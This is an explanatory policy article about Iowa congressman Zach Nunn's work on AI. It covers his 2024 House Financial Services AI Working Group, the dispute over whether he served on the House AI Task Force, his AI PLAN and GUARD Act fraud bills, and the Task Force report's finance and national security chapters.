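# Zach Nunn, the House Task Force on AI and its 2024 report

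## Which House AI group Nunn served on in 2024

Zach Nunn, a Republican congressman from Iowa, was one of 12 members of the House Financial Services Committee's bipartisan Working Group on AI in 2024. The group studied how banks, insurers, landlords and their regulators use artificial intelligence. The House also had a separate, House-wide Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, whose 24 members delivered a comprehensive report on AI policy on December 17, 2024. Nunn is not on the member lists that House leaders published when the Task Force launched and when it delivered its report, although some descriptions call him a member.

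Nunn came to the subject from intelligence work. From 2008 to 2011 he held a senior post in cyber counterintelligence at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. He then spent two years as a director of cyber policy at the White House's National Security Council before entering Iowa state politics and winning his House seat in 2022. In The Record's *Is this Iowa congressman the next House Republican point man on cyber?*, a profile from about sixteen months into Nunn's first term, the journalist Eric Geller judged that he had probably arrived in Congress with more cyber experience than any new member before him. At the time, Nunn also commanded an intelligence squadron in the Iowa Air National Guard. His seat on the Financial Services Committee and its national security subcommittee let him raise cyber issues, and it explains how he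 came to work on AI in finance. Sarah Trone Garriott, a Democratic state senator and Lutheran minister, defeated him in November 2026 after he had served two terms, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Sarah Trone Garriott wins election to U.S. House* (2026), which put his Air Force service at almost two decades.

### The Task Force

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the Task Force on February 20, 2024. Each appointed 12 members to represent the committees with authority over some part of AI policy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, was chair. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, was co-chair.

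The Task Force was to write a report, which the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) said would include guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals developed in consultation with the committees. According to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, the Task Force would not write legislation itself. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* describes the original aim slightly differently, as a series of proposals for legislation. The two accounts are compatible, since a proposal for a law is not yet a bill, but the difference matters to anyone who expects the report to contain draft statutes.

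None of the 24 members on the February list represented Iowa. The Republicans were Obernolte, Darrell Issa, French Hill, Michael Cloud, Neal Dunn, Ben Cline, Kat Cammack, Scott Franklin, Michelle Steel, Eric Burlison, Laurel Lee and Rich McCormick. The Democrats were Lieu, Anna Eshoo, Yvette Clarke, Bill Foster, Suzanne Bonamici, Ami Bera, Don Beyer, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Haley Stevens, Sara Jacobs, Valerie Foushee and Brittany Pettersen.

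Ten months later, the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* listed the same 24 names alongside the finished report. Both lists would miss anyone who joined after February and left before December. However, the same 24 people held the seats at the start and end, so this would have required an extra seat or a temporary swap, and Jeffries' office still described the Task Force in December as twelve appointees from each leader. The lists are very strong evidence of who served on the body that wrote the 2024 report, because they come from the two offices that made the appointments.

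### The Working Group

The Working Group was a few weeks older and had a much narrower subject. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Financial Services Committee, and Maxine Waters of California, its senior Democrat, set it up in January 2024. They chose two committee members to lead it, Republican French Hill of Arkansas and Democrat Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts. The ABA Banking Journal reported at the time that the group's topics included the use of AI in new financial products, fraud prevention and regulators' own work, as well as its effect on jobs in finance and how well existing rules fit.

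The group's Republicans were McHenry, Hill, Nunn, Young Kim, Mike Flood and Erin Houchin. The Democrats were Waters, Lynch, Sylvia Garcia, Ayanna Pressley, Sean Casten and Brittany Pettersen. The group held six roundtables between January 31 and May 16, 2024, and House Financial Services Committee staff wrote up what the members heard in a July 18 report (the Working Group report).

The first two sessions were for federal regulators. Bank supervisors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attended on January 31, and Treasury offices, the housing agencies and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) attended on February 6. They agreed that using AI does not excuse a firm from existing law. The CFPB said, for example, that a lender violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it uses AI to turn down an applicant and cannot explain the refusal. Some agencies said they needed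 nothing new from Congress, others thought legislation could help, and several complained that they lacked the money or technical staff to keep up. The Federal Reserve was concerned about the effect on financial stability if many institutions rely on the same outside suppliers for their models.

That worry came up again on March 22, when the group met people from the capital markets, including a securities exchange, a broker-dealer and an investor advocate. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, is expensive to build, so many firms may build on the same few models and make the same trades at the same moment. The staff pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading firms with similar algorithms sold at once and helped push the stock market down 9% within minutes. Most of the firms at the meeting had used older machine-learning models for a decade or more but were adopting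 generative AI slowly. They kept it largely for internal tasks such as summarizing earnings calls, partly because they could not always tell why a newer model had gone wrong.

Discrimination was the main point of dispute in the next two sessions, on housing and insurance (April 11) and on banks and other financial firms (May 1). Industry participants argued that AI lets lenders approve more people because a model can weigh rent payments and cash flow, which traditional credit scores leave out. One credited AI underwriting with 20% to 40% more loan approvals across groups protected by fair-lending law, with a 177% rise for Black applicants. Another reported approving 40% more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than traditional scores would have allowed. Members of the Working Group pressed the concern that a model trained on records from a segregated housing market will repeat its pattern.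 They also asked about landlords who rely on outside companies to screen tenants, but nobody in the room could say much about where the data came from.

The May 1 session also covered fraud. The kind of detection system the panel described builds a spending profile for each customer and flags payments that do not fit it. Because its makers train it on transactions from around the world, a small bank can buy protection it could not have built from its own records.

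The last roundtable, on May 16, covered national security and illicit finance and was the closest to Nunn's background. Panelists told the members that criminals were using AI to find weaknesses in banks' defenses and to get past identity checks with deepfakes, which are realistic video, images or audio made or altered with AI. One panelist said his firm had seen such attacks on financial institutions rise 450% in a year. Banks were using AI in response, but most of their monitoring systems still followed fixed rules and raised an alert only when a transaction crossed a set threshold. An AI model can instead learn from past transactions and flag unusual ones for a person to review. One firm claimed to catch 94% of faked voices, and another had cut false alarms in its suspicious-activity checks by 75%.

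Small banks were the weak point because single-branch community banks often lack the money and staff for these defenses. One panelist warned that an attacker could break into a small institution and move from there into the core systems that many banks share. Firms also said they were reluctant to adopt new monitoring models without some sign of approval from regulators. The Treasury had still not issued a rule on when banks may retire older systems.

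These numbers are weak measurements, though they are good evidence of what the industry was telling Congress in the spring of 2024. They came from panelists whom the staff did not name, several of whom sold the tools in question. The report also gives no starting figure for the 450% rise and no test conditions for the 94% detection rate.

Some members also visited AI experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Which members went is not in the report.

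The report ended with six takeaways. The first was that the Financial Services Committee should take a leading role in overseeing AI in finance and housing. The staff also wanted regulators to enforce existing law, including anti-discrimination law, while looking for gaps in it. They wanted regulators to have suitable tools, and suggested exploring a chief AI officer at each agency. The committee should keep working on data privacy, starting with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and study AI's effects on workers. It should also keep the United States in the lead on AI, partly by having financial regulators work with their foreign counterparts. Few of these takeaways commit anyone to a particular bill, which is unsurprising in a text that had to suit both McHenry's staff and Waters'. The Task Force later drew on the Working Group report for its own chapter on finance.

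None of this can be read as Nunn's own opinion. Committee staff wrote the takeaways, and the account of the roundtables does not name members. "One Member" thought a proposed SEC rule was too broad and might hold back AI in the capital markets, and another asked who is liable when a model fails. Either could have been Nunn or any of the other eleven members. The House Financial Services Committee (2024) quoted McHenry, Waters and Hill, but not Nunn, when it announced the report.

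The full House Financial Services Committee scheduled a hearing for July 23 to discuss the Working Group's findings, with witnesses from Nasdaq, Zillow, a credit union, the payments company FIS, the AI company Scale AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The committee's staff memo for the hearing, *AI Innovation Explored* (2024), lists four legislative proposals, including Nunn's AI PLAN Act, which would require three federal departments to address the use of AI in financial crime, fraud and misinformation. The bill shows what he wanted more clearly than anything in the Working Group report.

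### Valerie Foushee's statement

One piece of contrary evidence, on Nunn's own website, suggests that he did serve on the House Task Force on AI. In January 2026, he and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Expanding AI Voices Act, a bill to widen access to AI training and research at rural and under-resourced colleges. The announcement, the Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Broaden AI Research and Workforce Pipeline* (2026), quotes Foushee as saying that the bill builds on bipartisan work she undertook "alongside Congressman Nunn on the House AI Task Force".

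This source is worth taking seriously because Foushee was a member of the Task Force from its first day and Nunn's office published her words. Anyone who read the sentence without seeing the lists would reasonably conclude that Nunn had been a member too.

Still, it is a passing remark in a press release about something else, made more than a year after the Task Force delivered its report, and it conflicts with records from the time. *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), published on Foushee's own website and dated the day after the launch, lists all 24 members, including Foushee but not Nunn. In the 2026 release, Nunn comments on workers and students in Iowa and does not claim to have served on the Task Force.

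Assuming that Foushee meant the Working Group does not explain her statement either, because of the two 2024 bodies, she belonged only to the Task Force and Nunn only to the Working Group. Her reason for wording it that way is unknown.

The lists cover only 2024, so they cannot show who might have joined a successor to the Task Force. When the report came out, Ami Bera, a Democrat on the Task Force, told NOTUS that he hoped the group would not just disappear, since there was plenty of work left. But the claim at issue is that Nunn was one of the members behind the December 2024 report, and an appointment in 2025 or later would not make that true.

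People who know Nunn's record fairly well can also mistake him for a member of the Task Force, because he worked closely with people who were on it. On January 11, 2024, less than six weeks before the Task Force launched, he introduced a bill with Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and the New York Republican Marc Molinaro that would require federal agencies to follow established guidelines to protect Americans' data when they use AI (Office of Rep. Zach Nunn, *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Data*, 2024). Lieu later co-chaired the Task Force, and Beyer was a member.

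The House-wide task force of 2024 is also easy to confuse with the Financial Services Committee's earlier "Task Force on Artificial Intelligence", which held ten hearings in the two Congresses that sat from 2019 to the start of 2023. A reference to the committee's AI task force may therefore be accurate but have nothing to do with the 2024 group or with Nunn, who took office after those two Congresses had ended. The Working Group report by the committee's staff treats the 2024 bodies as separate. It lists the Obernolte-Lieu Task Force under "other key initiatives", next to the AI forums that Chuck Schumer and three other senators were hosting in the Senate.

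Only two members of the Working Group, French Hill and Brittany Pettersen, also served on the Task Force. Hill led the Working Group with Lynch, and Pettersen's bill on deepfake scams was on the July hearing list with Nunn's.

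## Nunn's case for a federal plan against AI-enabled fraud and foreign attacks

Nunn argues that AI will bring economic growth but will also give hostile governments and ordinary criminals a cheap way to deceive people, so the federal government should organize its defenses now. He made this case on March 21, 2024, when he introduced the AI PLAN Act. In *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Against Artificial Intelligence Misinformation* (Office of Rep. Zach Nunn, 2024), he named the Chinese Communist Party, North Korea, Russia and Iran as adversaries that would use AI for misinformation, fraud and other crimes. He said they would keep investing in the technology and that the United States needed a plan to thwart their attacks on its businesses, markets and families.

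Much of Nunn's argument rests on how easy AI hoaxes are to carry out. He told The Record that they have "a low barrier to entry" but are highly effective. A criminal who wants to fake a kidnapping no longer needs someone who can imitate the child, because software can copy a voice from a recording.

In the same interview, Nunn opposed heavy regulation of the companies that build AI. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. Nunn said that law was for wartime and that officials were writing rules for something they did not yet understand. He argued that America's adversaries had no guardrails, so American innovators needed "a long runway". This explains why his bill assigns tasks to government departments but none to AI developers.

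He also wanted adversaries to expect consequences for cyberattacks, which required effective countermeasures and joint action with other countries. The AI PLAN Act covers only the defensive part of this approach.

### The Pentagon image and the ransom calls

Nunn's office gave two examples of the danger in 2024. One was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that disrupted the stock market. The image spread on social media in May 2023, and share prices dipped and recovered within minutes. The episode was minor, but an attacker could profit from a similar fake by betting on a fall in prices. People would need to believe it only briefly, because traders and their software react to news before anyone has confirmed it.

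In the other example, criminals used cloned voices to call parents, claim to be holding their children hostage, and demand a ransom. Extortion is already illegal with or without AI, but AI makes the calls more convincing and lets one criminal target more families.

Both examples support Nunn's point about cheap deception. They are weaker evidence for his point about foreign governments, because his office blamed the ransom calls on criminals and did not say who made the Pentagon image.

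### What the AI PLAN Act requires

The current bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2025), would require the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce to send Congress a joint report within 180 days of the law's enactment and every year after that. The report would describe how federal agencies work together to protect American markets, people, businesses and supply chains from financial crime that uses AI. It would list the tools the government could use against such crime immediately, and the resources departments still need, including staff, with cost estimates.

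The secretaries would have to consult the attorney general, the US trade representative, the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the SEC, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, whose bureau handles export controls.

The text also names the risks that each report must consider:

- deepfakes
- voice cloning
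- foreign election interference
- synthetic identities, which are invented people whom criminals assemble from real and false details, often to open accounts
- false flags and false signals that disrupt markets
- digital fraud in general

Election interference is an odd item in a bill about financial crime. The bill treats "the dissemination of misinformation" as a kind of financial crime but defines neither term. Spreading a falsehood is usually legal in the United States unless it is part of something like fraud or market manipulation. The departments would have to decide how much political activity their report should cover.

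Ninety days after each report, the three secretaries would have to recommend new laws to Congress, along with best practices to help businesses and government bodies reduce the risks and respond to incidents.

The bill does nothing else. It creates no new crimes, puts no duties on AI developers or banks, provides no money, and sets no penalty for a late report. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) found no mandate on the private sector in the version the committee sent to the full House. It estimated the cost at less than $500,000 a year and $1 million in total through 2031, which Congress would have to provide separately in spending bills.

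### A plan or a report

Nunn's releases say the bill would produce a plan. Mass Insider (2026) reported that French Hill, who by 2026 chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called it a "comprehensive plan" when the committee voted. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026) called it a "strategy". The committee's July 2024 memo instead described a report on economic and national security risks, and the text of the bill supports that description.

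The legislative archive AGORA's *AI PLAN Act* reproduces the original version, whose official title began "To require a report". The 2025 version's title replaces "report" with "strategy". Its two substantive additions are the list of tools ready for immediate use and the inclusion of the SEC chair among the officials to consult. But a bill's title and headings do not create legal duties, and the sentence that creates the duty here still orders the three secretaries to submit "a report". The committee amended the bill in 2026, and CBO also described the amended version as requiring an annual report.

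The difference matters because a plan would settle who has to do what. Under the 2025 text, the departments could meet their obligation by describing their existing procedures, listing what they would like to buy and suggesting laws. Nunn's office says the plan would include using current enforcement tools, introducing new techniques that work across jurisdictions and promoting American innovation, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text requires any of these. A good report could supply most of what a plan needs, especially the cost estimates, but someone would still have to make the decisions.

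### The bill's progress in Congress

Nunn introduced the first version, H.R. 7781, in March 2024 with Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat. His office called hostile use of AI "imminent", but Spanberger said in the same release that hackers and scammers with ties to the four governments were already using it for financial crimes. The bill never got out of committee, and BillTrack50's *AI PLAN Act* (2024) lists it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

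Nunn reintroduced the bill on March 14, 2025 as H.R. 2152, with Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. By the end of that year, GovInfo (2025) listed six more cosponsors. Four were Democrats, including Eugene Vindman, who had taken over Spanberger's seat. The bill was also listed for a subcommittee hearing on AI in finance on September 18, 2025 (Congress Docket, 2025).

The full Financial Services Committee approved Nunn's bill 52 to 0 on May 13, 2026, according to *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026) by America's Credit Unions, a trade group that had written in support of the bill. The same day, the committee split 33 to 19 over a bill to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which financial firms could try out AI under a regulator's supervision without expecting enforcement action. The contrast suggests that Nunn's bill passed easily because it imposed no requirements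 on the industry and took no power away from regulators, which left neither party much reason to oppose it.

The committee formally reported the bill on June 24, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2026). The full House could then vote on it, but does not appear to have done so. It had little time, because it went home in September until after the midterm elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. The bill will die, as its predecessor did, unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Another member would then have to reintroduce it, because Nunn lost his seat in November.

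### Whether a yearly report would help

One possible objection to such an inexpensive bill is that it would change very little: three departments would write a document every year, but the fraud would continue. Congress is already considering similar studies. On the day it approved Nunn's bill, the committee also voted 52 to 1 for a study of how technology can help detect bank fraud. Brittany Pettersen's bill on deepfake scams would set up another group of agencies to report on how banks and credit unions can protect themselves and their customers.

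Himes answered a version of this objection in the Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Combat Artificial Intelligence Misinformation* (2025). He said the government is often "slow off the mark" with technology and has to keep pace with its adversaries. He called the bill a step toward ensuring that the administration could counter threats to markets and protect people from financial crime. His argument supports acting quickly but does not explain why a report is the right response.

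The American Fintech Council (AFC), a trade group, gave a better reason in a letter supporting the bill. It was glad that Congress would not legislate before fully understanding the threat. The AFC also asked the committee to ensure that the departments consult fintech companies, whose business the recommendations could affect.

Studying the problem first has some merit. Several regulators had told the Working Group that they were short of money or technical staff, and an itemized estimate would give Congress something specific to fund. A yearly deadline would also make it harder for departments to drop the subject. But Nunn argues that the country has to act quickly, and more than two and a half years after he first introduced the bill, it still isn't law. If it had become law that day, the departments would have owed Congress their third report by September 2026.

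### The GUARD Act and fraud in Iowa

Nunn introduced his other fraud bill, the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception (GUARD) Act, in April 2025. It would let state, local and tribal police spend certain existing federal grants on investigating fraud against older people, general financial fraud and "pig butchering", according to the official title in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025). In a pig-butchering scam, the criminal spends weeks winning the victim's trust, often through a fake romance, before steering them into a sham investment, usually in cryptocurrency.

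Police could use the grants to hire and train investigators and to buy software, according to the bill-tracking service PRIA. They would also run exercises with banks and appoint someone to deal with the financial sector. Federal agencies could help them trace payments on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers. A small-town police department is unlikely to have anyone who can do this. An investigator follows the stolen coins from one address to the next, hoping they reach an exchange that knows its customer's identity and can freeze the money.

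Police forces that used the grants this way would have to report within a year on what they spent and how it affected fraud in their area. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, would report to Congress every two years on the scale of scams, the methods scammers use and the amounts recovered.

The bill relies on existing grants (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on bank supervision, fighting scams*, 2026), so a police force that hires a fraud analyst may have less to spend on something else. The program would not pay defrauded retirees, who would benefit only if police caught more scammers or recovered more of the stolen money.

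The GUARD Act has advanced further than the AI PLAN Act. It also passed the committee 52 to 0 on May 13, and according to PRIA, the House voted 414 to 7 in favor of it on September 15, 2026. A companion bill had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee by May. The January deadline also applies to the GUARD Act.

Nunn promoted the bill by saying that "Iowa families lost nearly $100 million to fraud last year" in his office's *Nunn Bills to Protect Retirees from Fraud, Combat AI Threats* (2026). His office attributed the exact figure, $96 million in 2025, to the FBI and said it was more than $44 million higher than the year before, which would be a rise of roughly 85%. FBI totals of this kind generally come from victims' complaints, so they miss unreported losses. In a state as small as Iowa, a few very large losses can also change the total considerably.

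Nunn said scammers were using "sophisticated technology" against older people, but his office did not break down the $96 million in losses by method or by the victim's age, so the share that involved AI is unknown. Some of the criminals probably used cloned voices or messages written by AI, but plenty of fraud requires neither. The figure is therefore a much better argument for the GUARD Act, which covers financial fraud of every kind, than for the AI PLAN Act.

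### Nunn on banks, China and technology companies in 2025 and 2026

Nunn's office had earlier described the foreign threat as imminent. In March 2025, when it announced the new version of the AI PLAN Act, it said China, North Korea, Iran and Russia were "already using AI to mislead Americans". It also said local banks and credit unions needed protection from bad actors who could use AI to manipulate markets, steal data and gain an unfair advantage. The Working Group had heard a similar concern about small banks that could not afford good defenses.

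The same release described the Chinese AI model DeepSeek as an effort to collect data from unsuspecting Americans. The AI PLAN Act would not do much about this problem, which is different from fraud. Typing private information into a foreign chatbot may be risky, but it does not necessarily involve a financial crime.

Nunn made his strongest accusation in May 2026, when he said that foreign adversaries like China were "weaponizing artificial intelligence to manipulate financial markets". His office did not cite a particular case. The closest example in his releases on the bill is the Pentagon image, and nothing in them connects it to China.

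By February 2026, Nunn was more open to rules for technology companies. That month, an interviewer on Iowa PBS's *U.S. Representative Zach Nunn* asked him what Congress should do to stop computers from becoming "our overlords". Nunn, who also sat on the House's select committee on China, said that ChatGPT and similar systems had "very few guardrails" and that, as a father of six, he could not watch every screen in the house. He wanted "real parameters" to protect privacy, starting with children's, and said that technology providers should have "skin in the game" instead of just collecting the money.

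This is quite different from the long runway he wanted for innovators in 2024. The two positions are compatible, because his earlier complaint was partly about Biden's use of a wartime law, and rules on children's privacy need not slow research. Still, his remarks on television went beyond his fraud bills, which would put no obligations on AI companies. He also wanted to hold platforms with links to the Chinese Communist Party accountable, as lawmakers had done "for farmland", but did not explain what that would mean for software.

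## What the Task Force report says on finance, fraud and national security

The Task Force wanted Congress to leave AI in each industry to the agency that already regulates that industry, with no separate regulator for AI. Bank supervisors would oversee banks' lending software, and the Food and Drug Administration would oversee software that reads medical scans. This is sectoral regulation, one of the report's seven guiding principles. A related principle is that Congress should legislate in steps, because nobody understands the technology well enough to write one law for all of it. Another is that, before making a new rule, Congress should ask whether AI has created a new problem or only a new way of causing an old one.

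By that test, fraud is mostly an old problem, since stealing money with a cloned voice was already illegal. The Task Force accepted that AI had also created some new problems. In *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed a passage about risks that are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist".

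The report has 273 pages, 15 chapters and 66 findings. The number of recommendations is listed as 85 in the cover letter and 89 in the introduction. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) used 85 in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, while Iyer and Hendrix used 89.

Sectoral regulation depends on regulators who understand AI. In The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*, a member of the Task Force said that the agencies had the right experience but would need technical talent, testing standards and "pools of resources" from the federal government. Obernolte was more reserved about money. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) quoted him as saying that many departments already had the resources they needed and that AI could itself streamline government work. His view is hard to reconcile with complaints several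 regulators had made to the Working Group.

### The finance chapter

Sectoral regulation is easiest to defend in industries like finance, where banks have long used AI and regulators examine them closely. The Task Force found that the industry already relied on AI to process loans, trade and detect fraud. According to the summary by Kudrin and colleagues, it expected generative AI to help firms comply with regulations, work more efficiently and serve people who have little access to banking. It was also concerned about biased models, the security of customers' data and risks to the whole financial system. It found that small firms have a harder time adopting AI than large ones, which have more money and staff.

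Much of this resembles the Working Group's work, and the chapter's first footnote shows that the Task Force drew on the Working Group report. The footnote is the clearest link between Nunn and the Task Force report, though an indirect one, because committee staff wrote the Working Group report.

The chapter's discussion of fraud detection begins with the weakness of fixed rules. Suppose a bank's system raises an alert for every transfer above $10,000. A criminal who knows or guesses the threshold can send several payments of $9,000, while an honest customer buying a car triggers an alert. A model that learns from past transactions can consider many details together, such as the time of day, the device, the recipient and the customer's usual behavior. It might flag a $600 payment because it is going to a new account at three in the morning, but allow the car purchase.

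These models depend on records of past fraud and normal behavior, so they may miss new kinds of scams. They also have fewer signs of fraud to detect when a criminal persuades the real customer to send the money, because the password and device are genuine and only the recipient or the amount may look odd.

Banks also use AI to check that a voice or face belongs to a live person. A bank's app might ask a customer to turn their head or blink, then check the video for signs of a photograph, a mask or generated footage. Similar software checks phone calls for synthetic or replayed speech. Criminals use AI to imitate customers and get past identity checks. Neither side can expect a permanent advantage, because people who make fakes can test them against better detectors.

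The Task Force made six recommendations on finance:

- create conditions in which financial firms can adopt AI responsibly
- help regulators build up their expertise in AI
- maintain protections for consumers and investors when firms use AI
- consider regulatory sandboxes
- base regulation on general principles that can survive changes in the technology
- make sure that rules do not prevent small firms from adopting AI

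A rule based on principles would set a result that a lender must achieve, such as being able to explain why it refused a loan, and let the lender choose the software. A detailed technical standard would be easier to check but might be out of date within a year or two. With a broad principle, however, firms may not know what will satisfy the regulator. Firms had told the Working Group that they were reluctant to adopt new monitoring models without some sign of approval, and a sandbox is one way to provide it.

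The recommendations on small firms and consumer protection can conflict. Testing a model for bias costs a community bank more per loan than a national bank, because the community bank makes fewer loans. An exemption would help the community bank but leave its borrowers with less protection. A shared testing service, or a standard that suppliers meet on behalf of their customers, might avoid this trade-off, but somebody would have to build and pay for it. The six recommendations do not resolve the conflict, and a bipartisan group could agree on the general aims but disagree on a bill.

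### Voice cloning, phishing and deepfakes

The Task Force discussed fraud against the public mainly in its chapter on content authenticity, which is about how people can tell whether a recording or image is real. It cited two well-known cases of voice cloning. In 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone he thought was his boss at the German parent company. In 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard what she believed was her daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a ransom for the daughter, who was in fact safe.

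The cases call for different defenses. A company can require a second person to approve a large payment, or tell staff to call back on a number they already have. DeStefano had no procedure to follow and thought her child was in danger. She confirmed that her daughter was safe before paying anything. Nunn's office cited similar ransom calls in arguing for the AI PLAN Act.

The Task Force was more skeptical about phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. AI can write a fluent, personal message in seconds, but the Task Force doubted that AI phishing was more effective across a whole population. The distinction is reasonable because crude messages already reach millions of people at almost no cost, and some scammers may even prefer them because anyone who answers is likely to be easy to fool. A tailored message might work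 much better on one company's accountant without much changing the total number of victims. But even if the share of people who fall for a message stays the same, cheaper tailoring lets criminals target many more accountants. The Task Force was judging the evidence in 2024, and a measured rise in losses from AI phishing would be a good reason to drop the doubt.

The Task Force's advice to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms" shows the same caution. Kudrin and colleagues listed fraud among the threats that the chapter weighs against free speech, along with child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and political interference. The Task Force thought no single measure would deal with all of these, and favored a mix of technical tools and better public understanding, with media creators, distributors and audiences all taking part.

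Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, praised the Task Force for spotlighting fraud with deepfakes and voice cloning, and for recommending wider use of methods to authenticate content. These methods include attaching to a file a record of who made it and how it has been edited. They are useful to a newspaper that receives a photograph of an explosion, but they would have done very little for DeStefano, because a frightened parent cannot inspect the history of a phone call and a criminal has no reason to label a fake. Stopping that crime would take other measures, such as call screening, limits on who can clone a voice, or a password the family has agreed on in advance.

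The ACLU, a civil liberties group, thought the Task Force was "appropriately cautious" about deepfakes and digital identity. Caution about restricting speech is reasonable, since a broad ban on synthetic media would also cover satire and film effects. Fraud is easier to regulate because the law already punishes people who lie to get money, and a narrower rule against AI-assisted theft would threaten little legitimate speech.

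In its chapter on intellectual property, the Task Force also suggested allowing people to protect their "identity-based rights", meaning control over the use of their own voice or likeness. This could allow a singer to sue over the use of their voice. It is less useful against an anonymous caller because the police would have to find the caller first.

Criminals can also run some AI models on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the developer cannot withdraw every copy or monitor how people use the model. The Task Force acknowledged that criminals and foreign adversaries could misuse these open models, but according to The Hill it found limited evidence for restricting them. It did not rule out restrictions later if the evidence changes.

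### The national security chapter

The national security chapter is mostly about the Defense Department. The Task Force described the department's experiments with AI in logistics, operations and autonomous vehicles, and stressed that American forces need systems that work where an enemy disrupts communications. It called AI "a critical component of national security" and discussed China at length, saying it had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations. It also worried that the Chinese Communist Party would accept lower standards than the United States would before using AI as a weapon.

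Patent and publication counts are only a rough guide to military strength, because they measure how much research a country reports and are weak evidence of whether its armed forces can use the results. The concern about standards is more direct, but it is a forecast of how China would behave, so it is harder to check than a count of papers.

The chapter recommends that Congress focus on overseeing AI work that affects national security, support more AI training for Defense Department staff, monitor the department's policies on autonomous weapons, and support international cooperation on military uses of AI. The Washington Times (2024) interpreted this as a call for Congress to take a "more aggressive role", and reported that the Task Force wanted the House Armed Services Committee to lead on hearings. The oversight methods were the usual briefings, hearings and letters. The Task Force also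 acknowledged that members and their staff differ in how well they understand AI, which limits what they can learn from a hearing.

None of the four recommendations covers attacks on banks by criminals or foreign agents. The finance chapter discusses those threats and treats them as the responsibility of financial firms and their regulators. The chapter on the government's own use of AI recommends that federal agencies develop ways to use AI to defend themselves against cyberattacks. It notes that 80% of federal IT spending goes to maintaining outdated systems, which leaves limited money for new defenses.

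### Reactions

Fintech companies liked the finance chapter. The American Fintech Council (2024), the trade group that later supported Nunn's bill, said it "wholeheartedly agrees" with the Task Force's recommendations and called the report a step toward practical regulation suited to each use of AI. Its support is unsurprising, since its members stood to gain from sandboxes and lighter burdens on small firms. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, gave a more general defense, arguing that sectoral regulators can target risks that existing law misses and that Congress would avoid sweeping, untested mandates.

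Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, thought the approach came too late. In her view, regulating after the fact leaves people unprotected while preventable harm continues, as happened with social media. She wanted Congress to require basic guardrails, transparency and attention to safety while companies are still developing their products.

Her objection applies well to voice cloning. Police can prosecute a scammer after the money has gone, but the scammer may be abroad or impossible to identify. A company that sells cloning software is usually easier to find, and a law could require it to check that anyone whose voice is uploaded has consented. Criminals could still turn to open models, but the check would make the crime harder for those who rely on commercial services. Congress does not need a complete theory of AI regulation to study whether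 that benefit justifies the burden on honest users.

Lieu had conceded part of this point when the report came out. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, he said that AI was changing fast, that the Task Force members knew "we don't know what we don't know", and that the report was only a first step. This is a fair defense of moving gradually, but it does not explain why the first steps should exclude duties on developers, since uncertainty about a product can also be a reason to test it before release.

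On national security, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thought the Task Force leaned heavily toward adopting AI even where its benefits were unproven. She pointed out that Congress had passed a defense bill the same week with provisions to speed up the military's use of AI. Her criticism can be reconciled with The Washington Times' reading. The Task Force did want closer oversight of autonomous weapons, but members can hold hearings about a program while continuing to expand it.

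Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained instead that the Task Force had avoided the question of whether federal law should override the growing number of state AI laws. The Task Force had set out several ways to override them and recommended a study. For a lender that operates in many states, this question matters at least as much as anything in the finance chapter, because the lender may still face different state rules even if it has a single federal regulator.

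No public comment by Nunn on the report has turned up. That is weak evidence that he never made one, because remarks to a local newspaper or radio station are easy to miss. Without a known comment, it would be a mistake to present the Task Force's recommendations as his or to assume that he objected to them.

### The bills since December 2024

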